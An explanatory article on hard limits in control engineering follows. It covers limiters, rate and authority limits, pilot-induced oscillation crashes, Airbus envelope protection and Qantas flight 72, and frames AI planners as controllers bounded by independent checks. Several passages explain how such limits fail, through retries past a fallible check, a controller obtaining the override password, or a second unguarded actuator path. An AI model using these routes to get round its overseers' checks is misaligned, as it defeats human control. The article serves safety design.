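# Engineering hard limits on what automated controllers can command

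## Controllers, commands and the kinds of limit placed on them

In control engineering, a hard limit restricts what a controller can make a machine do, and the controller cannot override it. A separate device or piece of code, the limiter, enforces the limit whether or not the controller is working properly. Aircraft, securities markets and chemical plants rely on such limits. Their computers move control surfaces, send orders and open valves faster than a person could check every action, and engineers do not assume that the computers will always be right. Some engineers now treat AI the same way. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes learned policies and language-model planners that increasingly run behind a gate, which admits, modifies or rejects each action they propose. Whether such limits could bound a much more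 capable AI controller depends on how they work and what they do not cover.

### The control loop

In a plant that heats a tank of water with steam, a sensor measures the water's temperature. The controller, here a small computer, compares the reading with a set point (the temperature the operators want, say 80°C) and works out how far to open the steam valve. The instruction it sends to the valve is a command. The valve is the actuator, the part that turns a command into a physical effect, and the tank with its water is the controlled system. The water warms, the sensor takes a new reading, and the loop starts again.

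*Control Loop*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute NIST, lists the same parts and adds disturbances, which are changes in the process, such as cold water flowing into the tank, that produce new sensor signals. Murrill explains in *Fundamentals of Process Control Theory* that feedback is attractive because the designer does not need to know in advance which disturbances will occur. If the water cools for any reason, the valve opens further.

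The loop's weakness is that the controller relies entirely on the sensor's reading of the water. If the sensor sticks at 70°C, the controller keeps the steam on, and nothing in the loop corrects it.

A controller can also be a person. Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, gives the example of a pump that lets a patient recovering from surgery release morphine by pressing a button. The drug can kill and nobody can verify the patient's behavior, yet the pump as a whole has to be safe whatever the patient does.

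### Why engineers bound the controller from outside

It is often impractical to prove that a complex controller never issues a bad command, so engineers make systems like the tank safe by putting a limiter between the controller and the actuator. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes the general arrangement. The controller produces a desired command. The limiter receives that command and the state of the system, and passes on an actual command that stays as close to the desired one as safety allows.

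The limiter is usually much easier to verify than the controller because it has no performance goals. It only has to keep the tank from overheating, not heat it quickly or cheaply. Engineers also do not have to verify the limiter again when the controller changes, which matters a lot for software that changes every few weeks. Hobbs and colleagues caution that they intend the limiter to raise confidence in a system, not to replace the need for some confidence in the controller.

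Sha illustrates the principle with a programmer who has two sorting programs, a fast one that nobody can verify and a slow one that has been proved correct. A small, verified piece of code lets the fast program rearrange the items in a list but not add, delete or alter any of them. It then checks that the result is in order, which takes one pass through the list. If the fast program is late or wrong, the slow one sorts the list instead. The output is therefore correct whatever the fast program does, and would be even if a person sorting by hand took its place. Physical systems rarely allow such a complete check, because there may be no way to tell whether a given valve position is correct. For these systems, Sha uses a weaker test that rejects any command that might make the system unstable.

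The Therac radiotherapy machines of the 1980s come close to a natural experiment on hardware limits that work independently of software. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reports related software faults in two models. The Therac-20 had protective circuits and mechanical interlocks that worked independently of its computer. In the Therac-25, the manufacturer relied more on software for protection and did not duplicate all of that hardware. The faults in the Therac-20 injured nobody. Hospitals had installed eleven Therac-25s, which gave six known massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987. The comparison is imperfect because the machines differed in other ways too, but Leveson and Turner credit the interlocks for the absence of injuries from the Therac-20 faults.

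In 1983 the manufacturer analysed the Therac-25 and put the probability that the computer would select the wrong mode at 4 in a billion, without justifying the figure. A later review, *Safety analysis of the Therac-25*, found no faulty path through the code that controlled beam scanning and energy. But the code was so complex that the inspectors could not place much confidence in its reliability, and the manufacturer began to retrofit interlocks that did not depend on the computer.

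### Four quantities to bound

Suppose the engineers place these limits on the tank. The controller may open the steam valve to at most 60%, and may move it by at most 2 percentage points a second. The water must stay below 90°C. The tank may use at most 2 tonnes of steam a day. A separate device shuts off the steam if the water reaches 95°C.

The 60% figure is an authority limit, a cap on the size of a command or on the share of the actuator's range that a controller may use. The limiter only compares the command with the cap, so it needs no information about the tank. The 2-point figure is a rate limit, which a limiter can enforce using only the previous command and a clock. With both limits in place, the valve takes at least 30 seconds to move from shut to 60%, which gives operators and other protections some time to react.

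A state limit, such as the 90°C ceiling, restricts the condition of the system rather than the command itself. It is closer to what the engineers care about but harder to enforce, because a system can be within the limit and still be unable to stay there. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car travelling at 100 miles an hour, two feet from a wall, which has not yet crashed but can no longer brake in time.

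The tank has the same problem in a milder form. Assume the water warms by 0.1°C a second with the valve at 60%, and heating falls in proportion as the valve closes. Closing takes 30 seconds under the rate limit, and the water gains another 1.5°C in that time. A limiter that started closing the valve at 90°C would let the water reach 91.5°C. To keep the water from exceeding 90°C, the limiter has to start closing the valve at 88.5°C, or earlier if the sensor responds slowly.

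For moving machines, the equivalent calculation is stopping distance. *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (Or, 2026) gives the example of a warehouse robot that travels at 1.2 metres per second, takes 0.25 seconds to react and brakes at 1.6 metres per second squared. It covers 0.30 metres before the brakes act and 0.45 metres while braking, so with a margin of 0.2 metres it needs 0.95 metres of clear floor. If its sensors can confirm only 0.8 metres, the limiter should block the movement, regardless of the controller's confidence.

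The steam budget is a cumulative limit, which bounds the total effect of many commands. If the valve passes 200 kilograms of steam an hour at 60%, the controller could obey every other limit and still use 4.8 tonnes a day. The limiter therefore has to keep a running total that the controller cannot reset. Designers of run-time checks for vehicles have paid less attention to cumulative limits. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes earlier work as concentrating on immediate dangers such as collisions, whereas its own check tests whether a command leaves enough of the remaining budget to finish the journey.

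Each limit on the tank stops some faults and misses others.

| Limit | Quantity bounded | A fault it stops | A fault it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valve at most 60% open | Size of a command | A software error commands 100% | The valve stays at 60% after the water is hot enough |
| At most 2 points a second | Rate of change | A half-second sensor dropout makes the command jump from 10% to 60%; the valve moves one point | A wrong command climbs slowly to 60% and stays there |
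| Water below 90°C | State | The controller leaves the steam on too long | The shared sensor sticks at 70°C while the water goes on heating |
| 2 tonnes of steam a day | Cumulative total | Somebody leaves the drain open, so the water never gets hot and the steam runs all day | The tank overheats within an hour, on a tenth of the budget |
| Separate shut-off at 95°C | State | The control valve jams open | A technician has set both temperature sensors against the same faulty thermometer |

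### Four responses at the limit

A limit also needs a rule for what happens when a command would cross it. Suppose the valve is at 50% and the controller commands 75%.

The limiter can clamp the command, which means replacing it with the nearest permitted value. The valve then opens to 60% over five seconds. Clamping works well for quantities such as valve positions, where 60% is a reasonable substitute for 75%. It makes less sense for an instruction to open the drain, which has no permitted value nearby.

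The limiter can instead reject the command, leaving the valve at 50%. Rejection is weaker when the check is fallible and the controller may try again. Wan and colleagues consider a check that wrongly admits an unsafe action 5% of the time. If the controller submits ten different unsafe actions and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. With fifty attempts it is 92%. Many planners routinely retry after a refusal, so this can happen without any intent to cause harm. Repeated attempts don't make a comparison with a fixed 60% limit more likely to fail, because it gives the same result every time. For harder cases, Wan and colleagues propose fixing the whole set of permitted actions before the controller chooses, and controlling the probability that the set contains any unsafe action.

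A third response is to hand control to a simple, well-understood fallback controller when the system nears the limit. For the tank, this might be a thermostat that opens the valve to 20% when the water falls below 70°C and shuts it above 75°C. The hand-over has to begin while the fallback can still recover the situation, so *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI that controls machines, calls for enough lead time to cover delays in sensing and switching. It also calls for rules on when the main controller gets control back. If that happens as soon as the system is inside the limit, the two controllers may alternate rapidly and wear out the actuator. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* describes "latched" designs that avoid this by keeping the fallback in charge until the system meets a separate release condition or a person has looked at the problem.

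The most drastic response is a trip, which automatically puts the system into a safe state, meaning one in which people can leave it without further harm. At 95°C the separate device closes its own shut-off valve, which is not subject to the 2-point rate limit. The tank then cools, and somebody has to reset the device by hand. How well a trip works depends on how safe that final state is. The tank has a good safe state because it can be left to cool. A fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop in flight, so the best available equivalent may be to circle safely while somebody works out what to do.

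### Hard limits, soft limits and independence

A soft limit warns or resists, but whoever issues the command can override it. Auto GCAS, a system on F-16 fighters that pulls the aircraft up when it is about to hit the ground, is soft because the pilot can interrupt the manoeuvre or turn the system off. According to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, the system's designers ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions, and the off switch helped to win the pilots' trust. One pilot thought that a single false activation would probably lead pilots to switch the system off. Soft limits suit cases where the person in control may know something that the limiter does not measure, but they fail whenever that person is wrong and overrides them.

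Whether a limit is hard depends on who is giving the command. The 60% cap may be hard for the tank's controller but soft for an engineer with the password to its settings. If the controller can obtain the password, the cap is soft for the controller too.

A limit can also fail without being overridden if the same fault misleads both the controller and the limiter. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) warns that a safety filter which uses the same corrupted camera stream or map as the planner can fail together with it. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. The defence is to make the limiter independent of the controller in its measurements, logic, actuator and power supply. Sha also requires the software to be separated so that faults in the complex program cannot corrupt the simple one. Wan and colleagues add that the controller must have no other route to the actuator. If a second steam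 pipe had its own valve, for example, the controller could use it to get around every limit on the first.

Household hot water tanks are an everyday example of independent limits. UK Government's *Approved Document G* (2024), the building guidance for England, specifies that a tank with no open vent needs at least two independent safety devices in addition to its thermostat, so that the stored water never exceeds 100°C. Where a tank has more than one heat cut-out, each should have its own temperature sensor and its own valve, and an electrically operated valve should shut off the heat if the power fails. Scottish Government's *Danger from heat* describes a similar arrangement, in which the thermostat holds the water at around 60°C and a cut-out stops the heating if the thermostat fails. Both documents add protection separate from the thermostat instead of requiring a better one. Process plants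 extend this approach to far larger hazards and rate each protective function by its probability of failure on demand, the chance that it does not work when needed.

### From advice to full authority

Limits matter more as a controller gains more direct influence over the actuator. With advisory authority, the tank's computer only displays a valve position, and an operator turns the wheel. With bounded authority, it moves the valve itself, within the limits above. With full authority, it can move the valve anywhere in its range, with no limiter in between.

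CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US cybersecurity agency wrote with eight partner agencies, similarly distinguishes passive AI systems, which make recommendations, from active ones, which directly influence control. It urges caution with active systems because problems can escalate before operators notice them, and it advises plant owners to limit active control without a human in the loop. It also says that any process that uses AI should be able to revert to conventional automation or manual operation.

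A system can move along this scale without any change to its equipment. CISA warns that staff may rely too heavily on AI and lose the skill to run the plant by hand. An operator who accepts every recommendation has in effect given the adviser full authority, and if the operator's judgement was the only safeguard, no limit remains. CISA also says that large language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in industrial plants. A plant that followed this advice could still let a language model propose valve positions for the tank, but it would leave the 95°C trip to hardware that the model cannot access.

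## Limits on the size and speed of control movements in aircraft

Because an aircraft cannot stop in flight, its designers try to ensure that the pilot can still fly it if an automatic system fails. They can let the system move a control surface only a small distance, or restrict how fast the surface moves. Limiting the distance is fairly simple, but limiting the speed has contributed to several crashes because it also delays the pilot's corrections.

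### A share of the surface's travel

An elevator is a control surface, a hinged panel on the tail that pitches the aircraft's nose up or down. Suppose it can move 20 degrees either way. A stability augmentation system, which damps unwanted pitching, adds its own command to the pilot's, and the designers cap that command at 2 degrees. If the system fails and commands its full 2 degrees of nose-down elevator, the pilot can cancel the error with 2 degrees of nose-up elevator and still have 18 degrees left. If the system had full authority, meaning it could command all 20 degrees, the same kind of failure would leave the pilot's largest nose-up command only able to bring the elevator back to neutral.

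A cap on control movements limits the angle of the surface, not the force on the aircraft. Aerodynamic force rises roughly with the square of airspeed, so 2 degrees of elevator has about nine times as much effect at 450 knots as at 150. Designers therefore have to choose a cap that is safe at the worst speed, or lower the cap as the aircraft accelerates. A cap on each command also does not limit the total movement if the system can keep issuing commands, as MCAS could on the Boeing 737 MAX.

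Automated control of engine thrust can be limited too. A notice from the FAA, the US aviation regulator (Justia, 2015), describes a speed control for a Honda business jet that adjusts thrust only within a narrow band, and only when the pilot has set the throttle in a range typical of cruise. The FAA reasoned that because the system has so little control over thrust, its failures "should be minor".

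The drawback of a small cap is that the system can no longer help once it reaches its limit. Smith and Berry's *Analysis of Longitudinal Pilot-Induced Oscillation Tendencies of YF-12 Aircraft* describes how a pilot's abrupt corrections drove the stability system of a very fast US jet to its position and rate limits. The resulting delay helped sustain the pitching that the pilot was trying to stop.

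### What US rules require

The FAA's *Stability augmentation and automatic and power-operated systems* (2022) is section 25.672 of the US federal regulations for large aeroplanes (14 CFR Part 25). It applies to stability systems and other automatic systems that an aeroplane needs in order to handle acceptably. It requires a clear warning of any failure that could be unsafe if the pilot did not know about it. The pilot must be able to counter the failure at first without exceptional skill or strength, either by switching the system off or by moving the controls in the normal way. The aeroplane must also remain safely controllable after any single failure of the system.

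Section 25.1309 requires more harmful failures to be rarer. Under the FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), which revised the section, a catastrophic failure must be "extremely improbable" and must not result from any single fault. The FAA's guidance on the section, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), puts "extremely improbable" at about one in a billion per flight hour. The figures for the next two classes down in severity are one in 10 million for hazardous failures and one in 100,000 for major ones. An authority limit can therefore make a system easier to certify, because if it reduces the worst failure from hazardous to major, that failure is allowed to be a hundred times as frequent.

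Section 25.1329 covers autopilots and automatic thrust, and requires a quick-disengagement control on both pilots' control wheels (eCFR). Under the FAA's (2024) text of the section, a malfunction may not put hazardous loads on the aeroplane or push it dangerously off its path, assuming that the pilot "begins corrective action within a reasonable period of time". The rule does not specify this period, but the FAA's *Approval of Flight Guidance Systems* (2014) has test pilots wait after an ordinary pilot would have recognised the failure before responding. The wait is three seconds in climb, cruise or descent, and one second in manoeuvring flight or on approach.

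These times help determine how much authority is safe. If a failed autopilot rolls an airliner at 5 degrees a second in cruise, and the pilot takes one second to recognise the problem and three more to respond, the aircraft will have banked 20 degrees, which is easy to correct. At 20 degrees a second, it would have banked 80 degrees and would be almost on its side.

### The rate limiter and its delay

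A rate limiter stops the surface from moving faster than a chosen rate R. The computer runs the same calculation at every time step, of length Δt:

```
change = command − previous output
if change > R × Δt:    change = R × Δt
if change < −R × Δt:   change = −R × Δt
output = previous output + change
```

With R at 40 degrees per second and a time step of 0.01 seconds, the output can move by at most 0.4 degrees per step. If a fault makes the command jump from 0 to 20 degrees, the surface takes half a second to get there. That gives the pilot and other protections a little more time to respond, and the load on the structure builds up more gradually.

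Designers often have little choice about limiting the speed of control movements, because a hydraulic actuator has a top speed that depends on its size and fluid supply. *A Brief Study of Conditionally Enabled Phase Compensated Rate Limiters* (2008) points out that large aeroplanes cannot carry actuators much larger than they need. Designers may put a slightly slower software limiter in front of the actuator so that it never reaches its physical limit.

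Suppose the pilot moves the stick back and forth so that the command follows a sine wave of amplitude A and frequency ω, in radians per second. The command's highest speed is Aω. If Aω is below the rate limit R, the limiter has no effect. If Aω is about 1.9R or more, the surface always moves at its maximum rate, alternating in direction, and its position traces a triangular wave.

Klyde and Mitchell, in *Investigating the Role of Rate Limiting in Pilot-Induced Oscillations*, derive the lag from this triangle. The surface takes a quarter of a cycle, π/(2ω) seconds, to move from the centre to its peak, so the peak is πR/(2ω). It reverses only when it meets the command coming back the other way. By then the command has passed its own peak by some angle φ and has fallen to A cos φ. Setting the two values equal gives the lag:

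φ = arccos(πR / (2Aω))

With A = 20 degrees, ω = 6 radians per second and R = 40 degrees per second, the fraction is 0.524 and the lag is about 58 degrees of a 360-degree cycle. At this frequency, just under one cycle per second, the lag is 0.17 seconds.

The same formula shows what happens when the pilot makes larger movements at the same frequency.

| Amplitude of command | Highest speed commanded | Amplitude of surface movement | Lag |
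|---|---|---|---|
| 6° | 36°/s | 6° | None |
| 15° | 90°/s | 10.5° | 46° (0.13 s) |
| 20° | 120°/s | 10.5° | 58° (0.17 s) |
| 40° | 240°/s | 10.5° | 75° (0.22 s) |

Once the limiter is saturated, a larger command adds delay without moving the surface any further.

### How the delay becomes an oscillation

Suppose the nose rises too high and the pilot pushes the stick forward. The elevator is still completing its previous movement, so the nose keeps rising and the pilot pushes harder. By the time the elevator responds, the nose is falling, and the correction pushes it well below level. The pilot pulls back to correct this larger error, and the same thing happens in the other direction. Engineers call this a pilot-induced oscillation, although the cause is usually a mismatch between the pilot's actions and the aircraft's response.

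A correction that arrives half a cycle (180 degrees) late reinforces the motion it was meant to oppose. A loop's phase margin is the extra lag it can absorb before this happens. *Rate limiters with phase compensation in JAS 39 Gripen* (Rundqwist, Stahl-Gunnarsson and Enhagen, 1997) gives 45 degrees as typical for the control system of a modern unstable fighter. A loop with that margin at 6 radians per second already has 135 degrees of lag. Another 58 degrees brings the total to 193, so an oscillation can grow.

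The limiter also reduces the surface's movement by about half in this example, which partly counteracts the oscillation's growth. In a stable aircraft the oscillation may therefore settle at a constant size, though that can still be fatal near the ground. But a pilot who gets half the expected response is likely to move the stick further, which adds more lag. In an unstable aircraft the reduced movement is itself dangerous, because the automatic stabilisation needs the full movement to keep the aircraft under control.

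The National Academies' *Varieties of Aircraft-Pilot Coupling Experience* reports extensive rate limiting in most of the severe oscillations on record. Pilots get little warning that an actuator has reached its limit. In some older aircraft, the stick became harder to move when this happened, but fly-by-wire aircraft, in which computers relay the pilot's commands electrically, have no mechanical link to provide this cue.

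Careful testing can miss the problem too. The National Academies describe a test of a backup control system for the F-14 fighter that cut the maximum rate of the tail surfaces from 35 to 10 degrees a second. The team knew this might cause oscillations, so the pilot approached a tanker aircraft in small steps. The F-14 handled well until it was about five feet from the refuelling basket. When its probe made contact, it pitched so violently that it ended up above the tanker's tail, banked at 90 degrees. In a later test with a similar outcome, the pilot's stick movements tripled in the last seconds before contact, because the task suddenly required precision of inches instead of feet.

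### The YF-22 and Gripen accidents

On 25 April 1992 a YF-22, the prototype of the F-22 fighter, was making a low pass over the runway at Edwards Air Force Base in California. The pilot raised the landing gear at about 40 feet, and the aircraft began to pitch up and down. After four or five oscillations it hit the runway. The pilot survived.

According to Dornheim's *Report Pinpoints Factors Leading to YF-22 Crash* (1992), an account of the Air Force investigation, raising the gear switched the YF-22 to more sensitive control settings. A full forward push on the stick then commanded about four times the pitch rate it had with the gear down. The pilot's corrections drove the tail surfaces to their software limit of 60 degrees a second, which added 0.3 seconds of delay. The pilot thought something had failed, although nothing had broken, and had only 7.5 seconds before impact. In a simulator,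 the pitch oscillation died away quickly if the pilot let go of the stick, but letting go is hard 40 feet above a runway.

The flight data fit the triangular wave closely. The National Academies give the frequency as 4.2 radians per second. At that frequency, a surface moving constantly at 60 degrees per second would swing about 22 degrees each way, and the recorded swing was about 20 degrees. The sudden change in sensitivity started the oscillation, and rate limiting made recovery much harder.

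The Swedish JAS 39 Gripen is aerodynamically unstable, so its computer constantly moves the control surfaces to keep it steady. The pilot's commands and the computer's corrections move the same surfaces and are subject to the same maximum rates. Limiting the computer to a small part of the surfaces' range of movement would not work, because the aircraft cannot fly without its corrections.

On 8 August 1993 a Gripen crashed during a display over central Stockholm. *Rapport ML 1993:3* (1993), by Sweden's accident investigation authority, SHK, describes how the stick briefly reached its full travel to the right as the pilot rolled out of a slow turn. The aircraft rolled too far, and the pilot's correction drove the control surfaces to their maximum rate of movement. The delays between stick movements and the aircraft's response grew, and the aircraft began to oscillate in both roll and pitch.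 It was uncontrollable about 2.5 seconds after the roll-out began, and the pilot ejected. The National Academies quote an analysis in which the delay in pitch response grew from under 100 milliseconds to about 800.

The Gripen had a warning for control surfaces moving at their maximum rate, but it appeared only after the pilot had lost control. SHK found that the designers had delayed all warnings by about a second to reduce false alarms, without analysing how the delay would affect each one. A separate flight-envelope protection function, meant to limit the aircraft's angle and loads, was unfinished and did not prevent the final pitch-up.

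The pilot had broken the display's limits on height and angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. SHK nevertheless blamed the control system, which accepted commands faster than the control surfaces could carry them out. Its later simulations showed that the aircraft could go out of control well below the permitted angle of attack. The manufacturer, Saab, had known this could happen but judged that pilots would not fly in a way that triggered it. Saab's own landing simulations had also shown that handling deteriorated rapidly when the control surfaces reached their maximum rate of movement.

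The same pilot had survived the crash of the first Gripen prototype in February 1989. SHK attributed both accidents to defects in the control system, and Klyde and Mitchell list both as oscillations that involved rate limiting.

### Reducing the lag

Several groups have changed how rate limiters behave when the command reverses, some of them before these accidents. An ordinary limiter keeps moving the surface until it meets the command, even if the pilot has already begun moving the stick back. Klyde and Mitchell describe Saab's alternative, which uses filtered feedback to reverse the surface almost as soon as the command reverses. Fast, small corrections bypass this part of the system. A US Navy design from the late 1980s reverses an actuator when it is moving at its maximum rate in the opposite direction to its command. A method from DLR, the German aerospace centre, instead reduces large,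 fast commands before they reach the limiter, so that the surface can follow them without extra lag.

All three methods give up some position accuracy for better timing, since the surface may turn back before it reaches the position the pilot commanded. An early version of the Navy's method was sensitive to noise and could leave the surface with a growing offset. Saab put its method into production aircraft, and FlightGlobal reports that later Gripen software used 11 filters to restrict stick commands as the surfaces approached their maximum rates. Klyde and Mitchell regard such filters as a patch for aircraft that are impractical to redesign.

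The problem behind the accidents of the 1990s recurred in September 2004, when an early F/A-22, the production successor to the YF-22, flew through another fighter's wake and began to oscillate with growing amplitude. FlightGlobal's *Wake turbulence led to overstressing and $3.6 million-worth of damage to airframe* reports that the tail surfaces moved back and forth at their maximum rate but did not stop the oscillation. The aircraft landed safely. The U.S. Air Force's *flight control deficiency causes Raptor damage* (2005) gives a flight control system deficiency as the main cause.

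### The same limiter on different aircraft

A rate limiter that is harmless in one aircraft can make another unflyable. In 1997, students at the US Air Force Test Pilot School tested this in an experiment called HAVE LIMITS, which Klyde and Mitchell describe. Three pilots flew a jet whose computer could imitate other aircraft, using three simulated designs and seven rate limits from 10 to 157 degrees a second.

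One design was naturally stable and responded quickly. No pilot reported an oscillation in it, even with a rate limit of 10 degrees a second, and a limit of 30 degrees a second slightly improved the handling by smoothing abrupt movements. Another design had a very unstable airframe, and its computer had to stabilise it to make it handle identically to the first when neither had a rate limit. Every reduction in the second design's rate limit caused at least one growing oscillation. In one run at 20 degrees a second, the safety pilot had to take over after about 15 seconds.

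In both designs the limiter worked correctly and kept the elevator below its maximum rate. Engineers can verify that by checking the limiter alone, but this check can't establish that the aircraft will stay under control, because the limiter changes how the whole loop behaves. Engineers therefore have to design the limiter together with the aircraft, its software and its pilots, and check the combination again when any of them changes.

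A few good flights are weak evidence that a design is safe. In a later simulator study, seven pilots flew the unstable design with the limit set at 20 degrees a second, and six of them lost control. The seventh made gentler corrections and never reached the limit in two flights. Klyde and Mitchell remark that if the seventh pilot had been a manufacturer's chief test pilot, the company might have built the aircraft.

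## Flight-envelope protection

Flight-envelope protection limits an aircraft's speeds, angles and loads to the flight envelope, the range within which the aircraft stays controllable and its structure stays sound. Limiting only the size and speed of each control movement does not prevent a stall, because even small, slow movements can cause one if they continue for long enough.

Engineers often draw part of the envelope as a graph of load factor against airspeed. Load factor is lift divided by weight. It is 1 g in level flight, and at 2 g everyone on board feels twice as heavy. Autenrieb explains in *Quadratic Programming Approach to Flight Envelope Protection Using Control Barrier Functions* (2025) that the slow edge of the graph is the speed below which the wing stalls and can no longer produce enough lift. The fast edge usually reflects the strength of the structure. The load limits between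 these edges change with speed. Because lift grows with the square of airspeed, an aircraft that stalls at 180 knots in level flight needs about 255 knots to pull 2 g.

### Acting before the aircraft reaches the limit

The simplest form of protection clamps the pilot's request, for example to 2.5 g. But the aircraft may overshoot, reaching perhaps 2.7 g before it settles. Autenrieb points out that this can happen because clamping ignores how the aircraft and its control system respond. In *Design and Piloted Simulation of Envelope-Protected Control for Flying Wing Aircraft*, Atmaca, Stroosma and van Kampen (2026) set out to remove such overshoot from the Flying V, a proposed flying-wing airliner.

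As with the water tank, the limiter has to predict when to start correcting. Suppose the limit is a minimum height, and the aircraft is descending at 50 metres per second (about 10,000 feet a minute). It can pull up at 2 g. One g supports its weight, which leaves a net upward acceleration a of 9.8 m/s². The height it loses before levelling off is:

v² / (2a) = 50² / (2 × 9.8) ≈ 128 metres

If the limiter and the aircraft together take one second to respond, the aircraft falls another 50 metres in that time, for a total of 178 metres. The protection therefore has to act well above the floor, and the height it needs grows quickly with the rate of descent.

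| Rate of descent | Height lost, no delay | Height lost, one-second delay |
|---|---|---|
| 25 m/s | 32 m | 57 m |
| 50 m/s | 128 m | 178 m |
| 100 m/s | 510 m | 610 m |

The height needed to stop a descent also depends on airspeed. At 210 knots, an aircraft that stalls at 180 knots can pull only about 1.36 g, and would need roughly 350 metres to stop a 50 m/s descent even without a delay. A limiter that always assumed 2 g would act too late at this speed, while one that always allowed 350 metres would intervene unnecessarily at higher speeds. Automatic ground-collision avoidance on fighters has to account for this, whereas the protections on airliners mostly deal with stalls, steep attitudes and structural loads.

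### Airbus's limits

Airbus introduced digital fly-by-wire controls on the A320 in 1988 and used them to enforce all the critical limits. In normal law, the control mode for an aircraft without serious faults, the pilot's sidestick commands a motion of the aircraft rather than a position of the control surfaces. The computers work out how to move the surfaces, and they keep the aircraft within its limits however far the pilot moves the stick.

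Atmaca and colleagues give the values for load factor, pitch and bank in the table below. The other two rows draw on investigations of incidents involving an A321 and an A330.

| Quantity | Limit in normal law | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Load factor | −1 g to 2.5 g | Structural damage |
| Pitch | 15° nose down to 30° nose up | Very steep climbs and descents |
| Bank | 66° either way | Very steep turns, rolling upside down |
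| Angle of attack | Varies with speed; 5.8° on an A321 at Mach 0.675 | Stall |
| Airspeed | Near the maximum operating speed, which is 330 knots on an A330 | Loss of control, structural damage |

The limits on bank angle and load factor are closely related. The load factor in a level turn is 1 divided by the cosine of the bank angle, or about 2.5 g at 66°. An aircraft in a steeper turn could not hold its altitude without exceeding the 2.5 g load limit.

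The *Interim Report* (2015) by the BFU, Germany's air accident investigation agency, describes two thresholds for angle-of-attack protection. Above the first, AlphaProt, the sidestick directly commands an angle of attack. The computers return the aircraft to AlphaProt if the pilot lets go of the stick, and take it to the second threshold, AlphaMax, but no further, if the pilot pulls the stick all the way back. Both thresholds fall as the aircraft's Mach number (its speed relative to the speed of sound) rises.

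These protections depend on good measurements, so the computers withdraw them when too many components fail or disagree. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *In-flight upset* (2011) describes two fallback modes on the A330. In alternate law, some protections are lost, including the one against high angles of attack. In direct law there are none, and the control surfaces move in proportion to the pilot's controls. Airbus says the normal-law protections survive any single system failure, but some combinations of failures can remove them.

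Pilots can lose flight-envelope protection just when they have several other problems to deal with. In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed probes of Air France flight 447, an A330 over the Atlantic. The readings disagreed, so the aircraft reverted to alternate law, which lacks the normal stall protection. According to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*, the copilots had no training in flying by hand at high altitude with unreliable airspeed readings. They pulled the nose up and stalled the aircraft, although a stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds. All 228 people on board died.

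### Whether the pilot can override the limits

Boeing's fly-by-wire airliners, such as the 777 and 787, also have envelope protection, but the limits are generally soft. Atmaca and colleagues use bank angle as an example. A typical Airbus will not bank beyond 66° whatever the pilot does. A typical Boeing resists banking beyond 35° by making the control wheel harder to turn, but the pilot can overcome the extra force.

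Hard limits are most useful when a pilot has to react immediately. A pilot caught in a sudden downdraught near the ground can pull the stick all the way back and get nearly all the lift the wing can produce, without having to judge how close the aircraft is to a stall. Hard limits also help when the crew has not noticed the danger. *Undetected Decrease in Approach Speed, Triggering of High Angle of Attack Protection* (2014), by the French investigation authority BEA, describes an Air France A321 that slowed down on approach to Paris in 2012 without the crew realising. The protection activated and the aircraft suffered no damage. Flight 447 strengthens the case for hard limits, because its pilots held the aircraft in a stall despite a correct warning, and confused pilots might push through a soft limit in the same way.

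Soft limits are most useful in emergencies that the designers did not foresee. Aviation rules require an airliner's structure to withstand 1.5 times the largest load expected in service, so an aircraft limited to 2.5 g has some strength in reserve. In the pull-up example, 2.5 g stops the descent in 85 metres and 3 g stops it in 64 metres, if the aircraft is flying fast enough to reach those loads. A pilot about to hit a hillside would risk damaging the wing to gain those 21 metres. The pilot can also feel where the limit is from the added force on the wheel, which makes the limit hard to cross by accident. If the sensors are wrong, a pilot who realises this can overpower the protection.

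### Qantas flight 72

On 7 October 2008, envelope protection acting on false data pitched a Qantas A330 nose-down during level cruise at 37,000 feet off Western Australia. The aircraft was flying from Singapore to Perth with 315 people on board. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau traced the accident to a faulty air data unit and a flaw in how the flight computers checked its readings.

The A330 has three air data units, each with its own angle-of-attack sensor. For most measurements, the computers use the middle of the three values, so a single faulty unit has little effect. Angle of attack was an exception because sensor 1 is on the left of the fuselage, while sensors 2 and 3 are close together on the right. If the aircraft flew slightly sideways, both sensors on the right could be wrong by a similar amount, and the middle value would then be wrong too. Airbus therefore used the average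 of sensors 1 and 2 and checked them against sensor 3.

If sensor 1 or 2 differed too much from the middle value, the computer ignored the current readings and held the last good value for 1.2 seconds. If the bad reading lasted more than one second, the computer rejected that air data unit for the rest of the flight. Otherwise, when the 1.2 seconds ended, it accepted the next sample from sensors 1 and 2 without comparing it with sensor 3 or limiting how far the result could jump.

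On flight 72, unit 1 began sending brief spikes of false data. One spike triggered the 1.2-second hold and ended too soon for the computer to reject the unit. Another spike was present when the hold ended. The computer averaged the false reading of 50.6° with the correct 2.3° from sensor 2 and got about 26°, which would have meant the aircraft was deep in a stall.

In response, high angle-of-attack protection commanded 4° of nose-down elevator, and a separate function that counters pitching up at high speed added 6°. Airbus's simulations suggest that the second spike lasted about 0.4 seconds after the hold ended, but the response continued for 1.8 seconds. A rate limiter that normally kept out sudden errors slowed the return to the correct value. During those 1.8 seconds, the pilots' sidesticks had no effect on pitch.

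The aircraft dropped 690 feet and threw people against the ceiling. The accident injured 119 people, 12 of them seriously. Where the ATSB could establish seat-belt use, 93% of people seated without a belt were hurt, compared with 31% of those wearing one. Less than three minutes later the computers commanded a second, smaller pitch-down and then reverted to alternate law. The crew diverted to Learmonth and landed safely.

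Limits on the protection kept the accident from being worse. The 10° command was close to the maximum the two functions could produce together. Below 500 feet, angle-of-attack protection needed two seconds of high readings before it acted, which was longer than a single unit could send bad data without being rejected. The other function worked only at high speed with the flaps and landing gear up. When Airbus simulated a false activation just above 500 feet, the aircraft lost less than 100 feet of altitude even when the pilots did nothing.

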